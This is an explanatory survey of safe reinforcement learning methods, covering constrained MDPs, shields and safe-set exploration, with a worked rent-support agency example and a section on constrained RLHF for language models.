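| 100% (no data) | 51 | 10 |
| 12% | 500 | 104 |
| 7% | 1,000 | 217 |
| 4% | 2,500 | 625 |
| 3% | 5,000 | 1,667 |

As the data accumulate, the agency moves towards the best mix without ever exceeding the limit in expectation.

The table assumes that the agency draws lots separately for each household. Under the rule, the agency draws once per episode and follows the chosen policy to the end. If an episode were a month for the whole city, a single draw would have a 0.5% chance of putting all 10,000 households on an untested scheme. This would still satisfy the limit, because the limit applies to the average over the draw's possible outcomes.

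### Why a narrow margin slows learning

The last column of the table shows why bounds get worse as the Slater gap shrinks. With a baseline at 2.4%, the agency can put only about a fifth as many households on B at first, so it learns more slowly while almost everyone stays on the worse scheme. Zuo and Stradi prove that under this rule regret grows at most in proportion to √T/d over T episodes, where d is now the baseline's margin.

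They also give a new algorithm that does better if a safer policy exists. It first searches for a policy with a wide margin, staying within the limit while it searches, and then uses that policy as its baseline. If ρ is the widest margin any policy can achieve, the algorithm's regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). No algorithm that stays within the limit can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For the agency, a scheme with fewer evictions than A could therefore be worth finding even if its welfare score is lower, because it would leave more room for trials.

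The Slater gap, ζ, also affects how much data it takes to find a good policy that respects the limit exactly. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, Liu and colleagues need about SAH³/ε² episodes to find one within ε of the best reward, which is no more than the problem would take without a constraint. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, they need about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, so halving the gap quadruples the data.

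The price of harm explains the difference. To be sure of staying within the limit, the agency has to aim below it by as much as its estimates might be wrong, and the welfare it loses is the size of that buffer times the price of harm. At a price of 0.10 per percentage point, the buffer can be at most 0.05 points if the agency is to lose no more than 0.005 of welfare. Measuring an eviction rate near 2.5% that precisely takes about 260,000 household-months, or a little over two years of data from the whole city. A smaller gap can mean a higher price, which requires a smaller buffer and more data.

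Learning to comply with several limits is harder than learning to comply with one. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) study an agent that learns from a simulator. Their bound on the number of samples needed for exact compliance grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so replacing a single eviction limit with separate limits for five neighbourhoods would multiply the bound by 125.

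The guarantees on reward are much weaker in practice than those on safety. The regret bound for DOPE+ is H^2.5 × √(S²AK) divided by the gap. With 12-month episodes, 100 household states, two schemes and A's margin of half a point a month, this bound stays above the largest possible regret for the first 9.6 billion household-years, even ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 households, that is nearly a million years. The agent may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem is no reason to expect that.

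### Getting one safe policy at the end

Buckley and colleagues' algorithm, like many primal-dual methods, returns a random mixture of all the policies it went through. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture satisfies the limit only on average across draws, so the policy a user actually runs may violate it badly. In the rent example, the draw would pick B half the time. Lu and colleagues show the same oscillation in a two-option bandit.

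A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself. The usual way to get one is to reward the policy for being random, so that it responds gradually to the penalty instead of jumping. If the weight on randomness is 0.02, a penalty of 0.12 puts 27% of households on B instead of none, and a penalty of 0.08 puts 73% on B instead of all of them. The swings die down, and the policy can settle near the half-and-half mix. But rewarding randomness distorts the objective, so its weight has to be small, which slows learning.

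In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) cut the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶ in the standard setting with a finite list of states. Halving the error now takes 64 times as many episodes, instead of about 16,000 times as many. They also prove the first such guarantees for agents that must explore very large state spaces, if the problem has a suitable structure.

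FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo, Wang and He, has a last-iterate guarantee and keeps total hard violation nearly constant however long the run. That total can be large enough to include a violation in every episode of a long initial period, but the policy eventually stops violating the limit altogether. The algorithm starts with a large safety margin, which makes the limit much stricter than the real one, and shrinks the margin as data come in. It doesn't require a known safe policy, but it does require the size of the Slater gap. In experiments on randomly generated problems with 20 states, the margin was 100,000 times smaller than the one in the proof, which was too cautious to be useful. FlexDOME still kept violations near zero, but those runs didn't test the version that has the guarantee.

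### Changing rewards and unfamiliar states

Other work covers CMDPs with adversarial rewards, which may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as the value of rent support might when rents jump. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, proved the first bounds below linear growth for large problems of this kind, with both regret and soft violation of order K^(3/4). Later that year, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) improved both bounds to order √K and extended the violation bound to hard violation. In the earlier paper, costs still come from a fixed distribution, so its guarantee would not cover a sudden change in how readily landlords evict.

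Both papers assume that the designer knows a set of features that describes each state and action. Zhou and colleagues let the agent learn the features, which requires extra exploratory actions. Hard violation is of order √K if those actions are not counted, but if they are, the best balanced rates for regret and hard violation are both K^(7/8). *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) also excludes the runs used to learn features from its totals. That is reasonable for a simulator, but in a rent scheme the excluded runs would be people's tenancies.

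The main guarantees on hard violation compare as follows, where K is the number of episodes and the rates leave out everything except K and the safety margins:

| Work | Regret | Hard violation | What the agent must have at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | √K / gap | 0 | A strictly safe policy and its expected cost |
| Zuo and Stradi | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 | A strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost |
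| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | The size of the Slater gap |
| *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | √K | √K | Features that make the problem linear |
| Zhou and colleagues, counting exploratory actions | K^(7/8) | K^(7/8) | A finite list of models that includes the true one |

### Training language models from human feedback

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Safe RLHF turns this into a CMDP. The states are prompts and conversations so far, the actions are responses, and training maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness above a threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average over prompts, a model can meet it and still respond harmfully to a few of them.

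Primal-dual training can cross the threshold while the penalty weight is still adjusting. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to keep every version of the model that runs during training within the threshold, including slightly altered versions used only to collect feedback. They start from a model already within the limits and add a barrier term, η log(margin), to the objective. This term falls without bound as the margin below the threshold approaches zero. For the rent scheme, the agency would maximise 0.60 + 0.10p + η log(0.5 − p). With η = 0.01, the best share on B is 40%, which leaves a margin of 0.1 points.

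A barrier keeps the agent within its limits only if no single update is large enough to cross it. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the margin to each limit cautiously, from people's judgements of whether responses are acceptable, and use these estimates to restrict the size of each update. They prove that, with high probability, no version of the policy breaks a limit. In a small synthetic problem and a language-model task, their method kept a positive margin throughout. A primal-dual method repeatedly crossed the boundary, although it came closer to the best reward.

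The proof requires an enormous number of human judgements, of order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, where ε is the error and d is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. The paper stresses that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, doesn't depend on d. But even with 10 parameters, it is the larger term only when the error is below 0.00001, and that threshold is far lower for language models, which have billions of parameters.

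### What deep-learning versions lose

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the CMDP to policies represented by neural networks. At each update, it looks for the policy close to the current one that most increases estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the limit. Other deep-learning methods train the network to maximise r − λc and adjust the weight λ during training. These methods can handle camera images or the positions of a robot's joints, which have too many possible states to list.

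Methods that use neural networks don't guarantee that costs stay within the limit during learning. Li and colleagues note that such methods guarantee this only on average or in the long run. An update can look safe because the network's cost estimate is wrong, and neural networks lack the reliable confidence bounds that DOPE+ uses to rule this out.

Theorems about simpler approximations show how accurate the estimates would have to be. Lu and colleagues study policies that depend on a weighted sum of known features. For such a policy to come within ε of the best policy, the unavoidable error of the approximation must be of order ε⁴ or less, so a target of 0.1 requires an error of at most about 0.0001. An earlier result for the same kind of policy required an error of order ε¹⁶.

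## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A CMDP agent stays within its limit only if its own estimates of harm are reliable, and a neural network's estimates may not be. A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. The safety guarantee depends on that model, so the agent can use any learning method, and even learn badly, without weakening the guarantee.

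### What goes in and what comes out

The designer supplies a model and a safety specification, which defines the events that must never happen or must happen only rarely. The specification can cover timing as well as single states, for example "every household that gets an eviction notice sees a caseworker within ten days". Enforcing a rule like this requires adding a counter to the model for the days since the notice, which makes the model larger. In one test in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps. Tracking this takes 22 extra states, and combining them with the grid's 225 squares gives a model of 4,950 states.

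The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In another of their tests, a version of Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The coins can be arranged in about 270 million ways, but they don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent. Without the coins, the model has only 4,624 states. For the same reason, the rent agency's shield would need to include arrears and eviction notices but not welfare scores.

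A program uses the specification and the model to compute a list of permitted actions for every state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to use the list. In pre-shielding, the agent receives the list and chooses from it. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Pre-shielding is simple if the learning algorithm can accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several standard algorithms can. Post-shielding works with any algorithm but can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent proposes paying a tenant, and the shield pays the landlord instead. If the learning program credits the resulting welfare score to paying the tenant, the agent learns the wrong value for that action.

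### Treating the environment as an opponent

For an absolute guarantee of safety, the designer ignores probabilities and lists everything that could happen after each action. The program then treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome, a setup called a safety game.

Suppose the agency can pay rent support either to the tenant or to the landlord, and its model says that a household can move between six states as follows:

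| State now | Possible next states if the agency pays the tenant | Possible next states if it pays the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Up to date | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1. One month behind | 0 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2. Two months behind | 1 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3. Three months behind | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| 4. Eviction notice | 3 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| 5. Evicted (unsafe) | 5 | 5 |

The program works backwards from the unsafe state:

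1. It marks state 5 as dangerous.
2. It adds state 4, because the opponent can force a move to state 5 whichever payment the agency chooses.
3. It adds state 3, because the opponent can now force a move to state 4.
4. It checks state 2. Paying the tenant could lead to state 3, but paying the landlord leads only to 1 or 2, so state 2 is not dangerous. Neither are states 0 and 1, so the program stops.

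The shield permits any action that cannot lead to a dangerous state. It allows both payments in states 0 and 1, but only payment to the landlord in state 2, so it blocks an action that might cause eviction three steps later. Computing the shield takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which makes it practical for large models.

If the model is right, a household that starts in states 0 to 2 will never lose its home, whatever the agent learns. The shield also blocks no action unnecessarily. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both properties as a theorem: when the permitted risk is zero, a shield can make every policy safe without changing any policy that was already safe.

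Shielding can also speed up learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because it didn't have to learn to avoid collisions.

The weakness of this approach is that adding one possible outcome can change which states count as dangerous. If a household two months behind could fall further behind even when the agency pays the landlord, state 2 becomes dangerous too. And if any household could fall a month further behind whatever the agency does, for instance after losing a job, every state is dangerous and no shield exists. A real agency would be in this position, so it would have to accept some risk.

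### Shields that allow some risk

A probabilistic shield limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, h, called the horizon. Let m_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise m₀(s) = 0, and

m_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m_{h−1}(s′)

m_h(s) = minₐ m_h(s, a).

The first formula gives the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits a if this risk is no higher than the limit.

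Suppose a household two months behind on rent has a 20% chance of getting an eviction notice next month if the agency pays the tenant, and a 5% chance if it pays the landlord. After a notice, the safest response still leaves a 20% chance of eviction in the following month. Over two months, the risk of eviction is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% for paying the tenant and 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% for paying the landlord. With a limit of 3%, the shield blocks payment to the tenant. With a horizon of one month, both risks are zero, so the shield permits either payment.

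Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shield can allow many unsafe episodes if its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is too short, but that a longer horizon can reduce reward. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the more rewarding road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps, the agent took the other road and had no unsafe episodes, but its reward fell by almost half. In another environment, where the best rewards lay close to a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

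A shield that permits a little risk can be better for learning than one that permits none. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which wind could blow a drone into buildings. Agents whose shields permitted a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with a shield that permitted no risk.

### How permitted risks add up

Suppose one version of the scheme carries an 8% risk of eviction each month, another carries none, and the limit is 10% over four months. The risky version can be used for one month but not two, because two months would bring the total risk to 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%.

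A memoryless shield, whose decisions depend only on the current state, will still permit the risky version every month. Each time, the shield calculates the risk of using the risky version now and the safe one afterwards, which is 8%. Four uses bring the total risk to 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, and after a year it is 63%.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar example to compare three rules. The shield can permit the risky action every time, only if the agent hasn't used it before, or never. Never permitting it is safe here, but in other problems this rule would block every action even though safe policies exist. Permitting it only once requires the shield to account for the past, which tends to make it conservative and hard to compute. The article favors permitting it every time, while acknowledging that the resulting policy may break the limit. Brorholt and colleagues also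 use a memoryless shield to keep the computation manageable.

Heck and colleagues measure the risk an agent has already taken. For each past choice, they multiply the resulting increase in the lowest achievable risk by the probability of having reached that point. In the example, the first use adds 0.08. The second would add 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074 and bring the total to 0.154, so a shield with a limit of 0.10 blocks it.

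This running total follows a single path, but a limit on probability also covers paths the agent didn't take. Suppose a household is equally likely to face a job loss or a rent rise next month. In either case, the agent can choose a bold option with a 16% risk of eviction or a cautious one with none. A policy that is bold in only one of the two cases has a total risk of 8%, but a policy that is bold in both has a total risk of 16%, which breaks the 10% limit.

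If a job loss occurs, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after a rent rise. Permitting the bold option in both cases would allow an unsafe policy, but blocking it in either case would interfere with a safe one. Heck and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some environments no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

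They offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the other paths, so it permits the bold option in both cases and can break the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, so it keeps to the limit but blocks the bold option in both cases. A saturated shield divides up the risk in advance so that it can't permit any further policy without breaking the limit. For example, it might always permit the bold option after a job loss, which uses 8 of the 10 points, and permit it with a probability of up to one in four after a rent rise, which uses the other 2.

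To approach a saturated shield, a program starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the permitted list if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. A useless choice early in the log can use up some of the permitted risk and leave too little for a better one later. The program can also do this while the agent is running, but it must wait until an episode ends to update the list. If it updated immediately, it would permit the bold option in whichever case came up, and the total risk would be 16% again.

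Heck and colleagues tested these shields on several simulated agents. One managed the power of a battery-run device and ignored safety, so it reached a bad state 47.9% of the time. An older kind of shield, which checks the added risk of each action separately, did not change this rate, even with a 1% limit. The new shield, built while the agent was running, reduced it to 1.0% with a 1% limit and to 4.7% with a 5% limit. It also permitted more of the agent's choices than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

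### Letting the agent divide up its own risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the remaining risk allowance part of the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance, and each must be at least the minimum risk in its state.

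In the four-month example, the agent starts with an allowance of 10%. If the agent uses the risky version once and the household keeps its home, the remaining allowance is at most y, where 0.08 × 1 + 0.92y = 0.10. This gives a y of about 2.2%, which is less than the 8% risk of using the risky version again. The agent could still use it with a probability of about 27%, which would bring the total risk to 10%.

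With this method, every policy that follows the rules is safe, and the best safe policy remains available. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because here the agent gives the shield extra information. To be bold after a job loss, the agent has to assign that case an allowance of 16%, which leaves at most 4% for a rent rise.

In tests that included a Pacman maze with more than 100,000 states, the agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It also earned more reward than agents trained with constrained policy optimisation or with a penalty for harm. It usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly when the most direct route to the goal was dangerous. This shielding method requires the designer to know the probabilities that matter for safety.

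### When the probabilities are unknown

If a designer doesn't know these probabilities and estimates them from data, treating the estimates as exact can make the shield miss a real risk. For example, if none of 50 households on a new version loses its home in a month, the estimated risk is zero and the shield would treat the version as harmless, even though a standard 95% confidence interval for the risk extends up to 7.1%.

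Robust shields use the whole interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability in the model with a set of possible values and calculate risk using the worst value in each set. They then apply the same risk allowances as in the 2025 method. If the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits satisfies the limit in the real environment. In their tests, this condition holds with 95% confidence.

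They compared these shields with shields built on point estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate. The robust shields met that level but earned less at first, and their results came close to those of a shield with full knowledge as data accumulated. Each safety figure came from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three runs, so the figures are rough.

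In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the sets so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. No amount of data can show that an unobserved outcome is impossible, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least a certain probability.

The samples came from a simulator that tried every action in every state, including dangerous ones. Brorholt and colleagues instead let the agent learn the probabilities as it goes, starting from a list of possible outcomes. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it. A blocked action produces no data, so with a robust shield the interval may never get narrower.

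Their solution is to have the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action in 5% of steps. For the rent agency, this would mean about 500 unprotected random choices a month. Even with these random steps, robust shields did not always lead to safer policies. In an aircraft simulation, the shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had explored early, because safer routes were still too uncertain.

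Point estimates failed in the opposite way in one of these experiments. An ant had to walk around a predator to reach its goal, but it hardly left its starting area when its shield used point estimates. The estimates initially treated all possible outcomes of an action as equally likely, which can make an untried action look very dangerous.

Another approach relies on a backup policy that can return the system to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a statistical model that predicts the next state with a margin of error. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup policy then took over. It permits the action only if the predicted range of states stays safe and ends in a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely.

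To control the total risk, Goodall and Belardinelli divide it among the steps. A limit of 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps keeps the total to at most 10%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The method is simple but strict. In the four-month example, each month would get 2.5%, so the agent could never use the version with an 8% risk.

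The shielded agents had some safety violations earlier in training, before the model's margins of error were reliable, but by the end they had none in any of the ten test environments. In the most complex test, a hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the backup policy kept the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps. The designer has to supply that policy and the region in which it is safe.

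### Writing a shield for rent support

According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), few reinforcement learning projects use shields because building the models takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. The paper provides software and ready-made models for grid worlds. The rent agency would have to write its own specification and model.

The agency's limit, an eviction rate of 2.5% across the city, doesn't translate easily into a specification. A shield for the whole city would have to track all 10,000 households. Even a model that included only the number of households in each of the six states would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ states, while current methods can handle billions.

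The agency could give each household its own shield, but a 2.5% monthly limit would not work. A household that is up to date can't lose its home within a month, so the shield would permit every version. A household with an eviction notice might face a risk above 2.5% whatever the agency did, so the shield would permit none. The agency would need a longer horizon and a separate limit for each starting position, such as the risk under the current scheme plus a small margin. It would also need a fallback for households that no action can bring within the limit. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest available.

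The model has to include anything that could make the safest action unavailable. Suppose that action is an emergency grant, and the agency can afford 100 grants a month. Separate shields would each calculate risk assuming a grant would be available, and together they could allow enough risk that 300 households need one in the same month. The agency would have to reserve grants in advance or include the fund in the model.

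It would also need a lot of data. With five stages before eviction, ten types of household and six types of landlord, the model has 300 states. Four versions of the scheme make 1,200 combinations of state and action. At 1,000 observations each, that is 1.2 million household-months, or ten years of the agency's entire caseload, even if households were spread evenly across the states. The estimates would have to stay valid for those ten years, although landlords may change their behaviour in response to the scheme.

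The agency's records could supply the data for the 300 combinations that involve the current scheme. For the other 900, a robust shield would block nearly everything until someone supplied evidence or assumptions. Caseworkers might be confident, for example, that paying two days earlier can't push a household more than one month further behind. They would find it much harder to say how bad the outcome could be when a household with an eviction notice moves to an untested version, and the agency could not test this without taking the risk that the shield is meant to prevent.

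## How can an agent enlarge a known safe set?

With safe-set methods, the agency can cautiously test new versions of the scheme. It starts from a setting already known to be safe and tests others so close to it that they can't be much worse. It uses the results to certify settings a little further out as safe, then repeats the process.

An agent can enlarge its safe set only if results at one setting carry information about neighbouring settings. Yang and colleagues prove this for agents that don't know how their environment responds to actions. Such an agent collects data only inside its safe set, so those data must also reduce uncertainty outside it. That requires some kind of continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

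### One step of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, and most later methods build on it. SafeOpt chooses among a finite list of settings. Its operator supplies a safety threshold h, a safe seed (the set of settings known to be safe before learning starts) and a Lipschitz constant L (the fastest rate at which the outcome can change as the setting changes).

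Suppose the agency wants to vary the monthly payment, now £500, and requires average welfare to be at least 0.55 at every payment it tries. Suppose also that a change of one pound can't change average welfare by more than 0.001. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if, for some x already in the safe set,

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound at x and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. The agency has years of records on the current payment, so the lower bound there is practically the average itself, 0.60. A change of £50 could lower welfare by at most 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, which leaves 0.55. The agency can therefore certify every payment from £450 to £550 before trying any of them.

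### Choosing the next test

SafeOpt tests a certified setting only if it is an expander or a maximiser. An expander is a setting where a good enough result would certify a new setting, which the agent checks by putting the upper confidence bound into the formula in place of the lower one. A maximiser is a setting that could still be the best, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The agent tests whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

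If we use L alone to bound the untested payments, the widest gaps are at £450 and £550, where average welfare could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. Suppose the agency puts 1,000 households on each for a month:

| Payment | Estimated welfare | Confidence bounds | Newly certified payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| £450 | 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.59 | None |
| £550 | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.65 | £551 to £610 |

The current payment is no longer a maximiser, because its 0.60 is below the lower bound at £550. The next test is at £610, where welfare could be anything from 0.55 to 0.71.

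The agent needs expanders because the most promising settings may not be the ones that enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the boundary and got stuck.

In the original SafeOpt, one function is both the goal and the safety measure, but the agency also has a limit on evictions. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) allows separate safety functions, and its algorithm expands the safe set before looking for the best setting. If the eviction rate can't change by more than 0.01 percentage points per pound, the gap between 2.0% and the 2.5% limit means that payments up to £50 higher or lower also stay within that limit. A payment would have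 to pass both safety tests.

### Testing near the edge

SafeOpt tends to test settings at the edge of the set it has certified as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies a version of SafeOpt to drones, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on this boundary and that testing them makes exploration efficient. These settings also have no margin for error, so if L is slightly too low, the households in these trials are the first to fall below the threshold.

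The threshold is also the households' only protection. The month at £450 lowers welfare by an average of 0.03 points in each of 1,000 households, or 30 points in all, and SafeOpt gives this loss no weight because average welfare, at 0.57, is above the threshold of 0.55. It may even test £450 again, since a result at the upper bound of 0.59 would certify payments down to £410 as safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, including directions known to be suboptimal. The paper proposes a method that expands it only towards settings that could still be the best.

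### Predicting untested settings

SafeOpt gets its confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that starts with an assumption about how similar outcomes are at settings a given distance apart. Given some data, it predicts an average and a standard deviation for every setting, tested or not. The standard deviation is small near £550, where 1,000 households have supplied data, and grows with distance from there. The bounds are the predicted average plus or minus √β standard deviations. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has had so far, so its safe set never shrinks.

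Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe. After a finite number of tests, it also identifies a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The proof uses

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of tests, B limits how irregular the true function can be, and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about it. Even if γ is only 1, ten tests with a 5% chance of failure require bounds more than 200 standard deviations wide on each side. Bounds that wide would certify almost nothing, so experimenters often use much narrower ones.

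In tests on recorded film ratings, the method very rarely recommended a film to someone who had rated it below the threshold. In data from rats with spinal injuries, it explored a large share of the safely reachable settings for electrical stimulation.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants leave L out of the safe-set calculation. These variants can instead certify a setting when its own lower bound is above the threshold. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) keeps the safe set, expanders and maximisers but calculates the uncertainty differently.

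### States the agent has to travel through

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other. In an MDP, the agent may have to pass through other states to reach a new one, and it may not be able to leave once it arrives. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore lets a certified state join the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from the current set and can return to that set through certified states.

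Suppose tenants gain a legal right to keep any payment above £580. The agency's data may show that £600 is safe, but the agency could never go back to £500 after paying it, so the agent doesn't try it. The rule excludes £600 even if paying it forever would do no harm.

Moldovan and Abbeel also required that the agent be able to return, but their agent was unsure where its actions led. The condition is much easier to check here because the agent knows where each action leads and is unsure only about which states are safe.

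In a simulation, a rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars containing a crater it couldn't climb out of. It covered more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that didn't check for a way back soon reached a state with no safe path onwards. Another version, without expanders, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The rover's bounds were only about 1.4 standard deviations wide on each side. Even if the model is right, such a lower bound is too high about 8% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this run, which was observed to be safe but not guaranteed to be.

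### CoLSafe-MDP on Martian terrain

Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with local averages. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of a state from measurements taken within a distance λ of it. A new measurement changes only the estimates nearby, so each update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

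The algorithm assumes a finite set of states, known transitions with no randomness, a safe seed, and a known L for both reward and safety. Measurements may be noisy, provided the spread of the noise has a known limit. The transition assumption would hold for the agency if the state were the payment level, which the agency sets itself, but not if it were a household's arrears.

The margin of error has two parts. The first, Lλ, allows for real differences between a state and its neighbours and never shrinks. The second allows for noise and shrinks with more measurements. With the values used in the Mars test, Lλ is 0.08, while the noise part falls from about 0.27 after one measurement to about 0.02 after 100. If the agency pooled results from payments within £20 of each other, its margin would always include 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 for real differences between those payments.

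CoLSafe-MDP first explores without regard to reward. It travels through certified states to the most uncertain expander. An expander here is a certified state one step from a state that might be safe. Once uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe set, CoLSafe-MDP searches for the most rewarding policy within it.

By the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. The proof goes one expansion at a time. If all the bounds are right, the true safety value at a known safe state s is at least ℓ(s). A state s′ at distance d from s then has a true value of at least ℓ(s) − Ld, and the algorithm adds s′ to the safe set only if this lower bound is at least h.

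A second theorem guarantees that exploration ends after a finite number of steps and that the final policy's total reward is within 2b/(1 − γ) of that of the best policy restricted to the safe space. Here γ is the discount factor, and b, the target for the margin of error, must be larger than Lλ. With the values from the test, this bound is more than 16, which is fairly loose if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the largest possible total is then 100.

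For the Mars test, Murali and colleagues used a 40 by 40 grid where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe, about a sixth of the area. They compared CoLSafe-MDP with a method based on Gaussian processes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020):

| | CoLSafe-MDP | Gaussian-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
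| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |

The figure of 1,979 in the last row can't be a count of distinct safe cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells. This makes the reported threefold advantage hard to interpret. No violations were observed, but the theorem guarantees that result only if the value of L is high enough for the Martian terrain, and that value came from an earlier test on an artificial grid.

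CoLSafe-MDP needs less computing time than the competing method but more rounds of exploration. That trade-off suits a rover with a weak processor. It suits the agency poorly, because ten seconds of computing is negligible there, while each extra trial takes a month and affects tenants.

### Growing a set of safe policies

A robot has too many possible positions and speeds to certify one by one. Several recent methods instead track which policies are safe. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state with a margin of error, and it accepts a policy only if the policy's cost would stay within the limit under every plausible version of the model.

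*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from an initial set of safe policies. It adds a new policy if the worst plausible cost of a known safe one, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, stays within the limit. The agent first runs the safe policies whose results it can predict least well, and only later pursues reward.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. However, its bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

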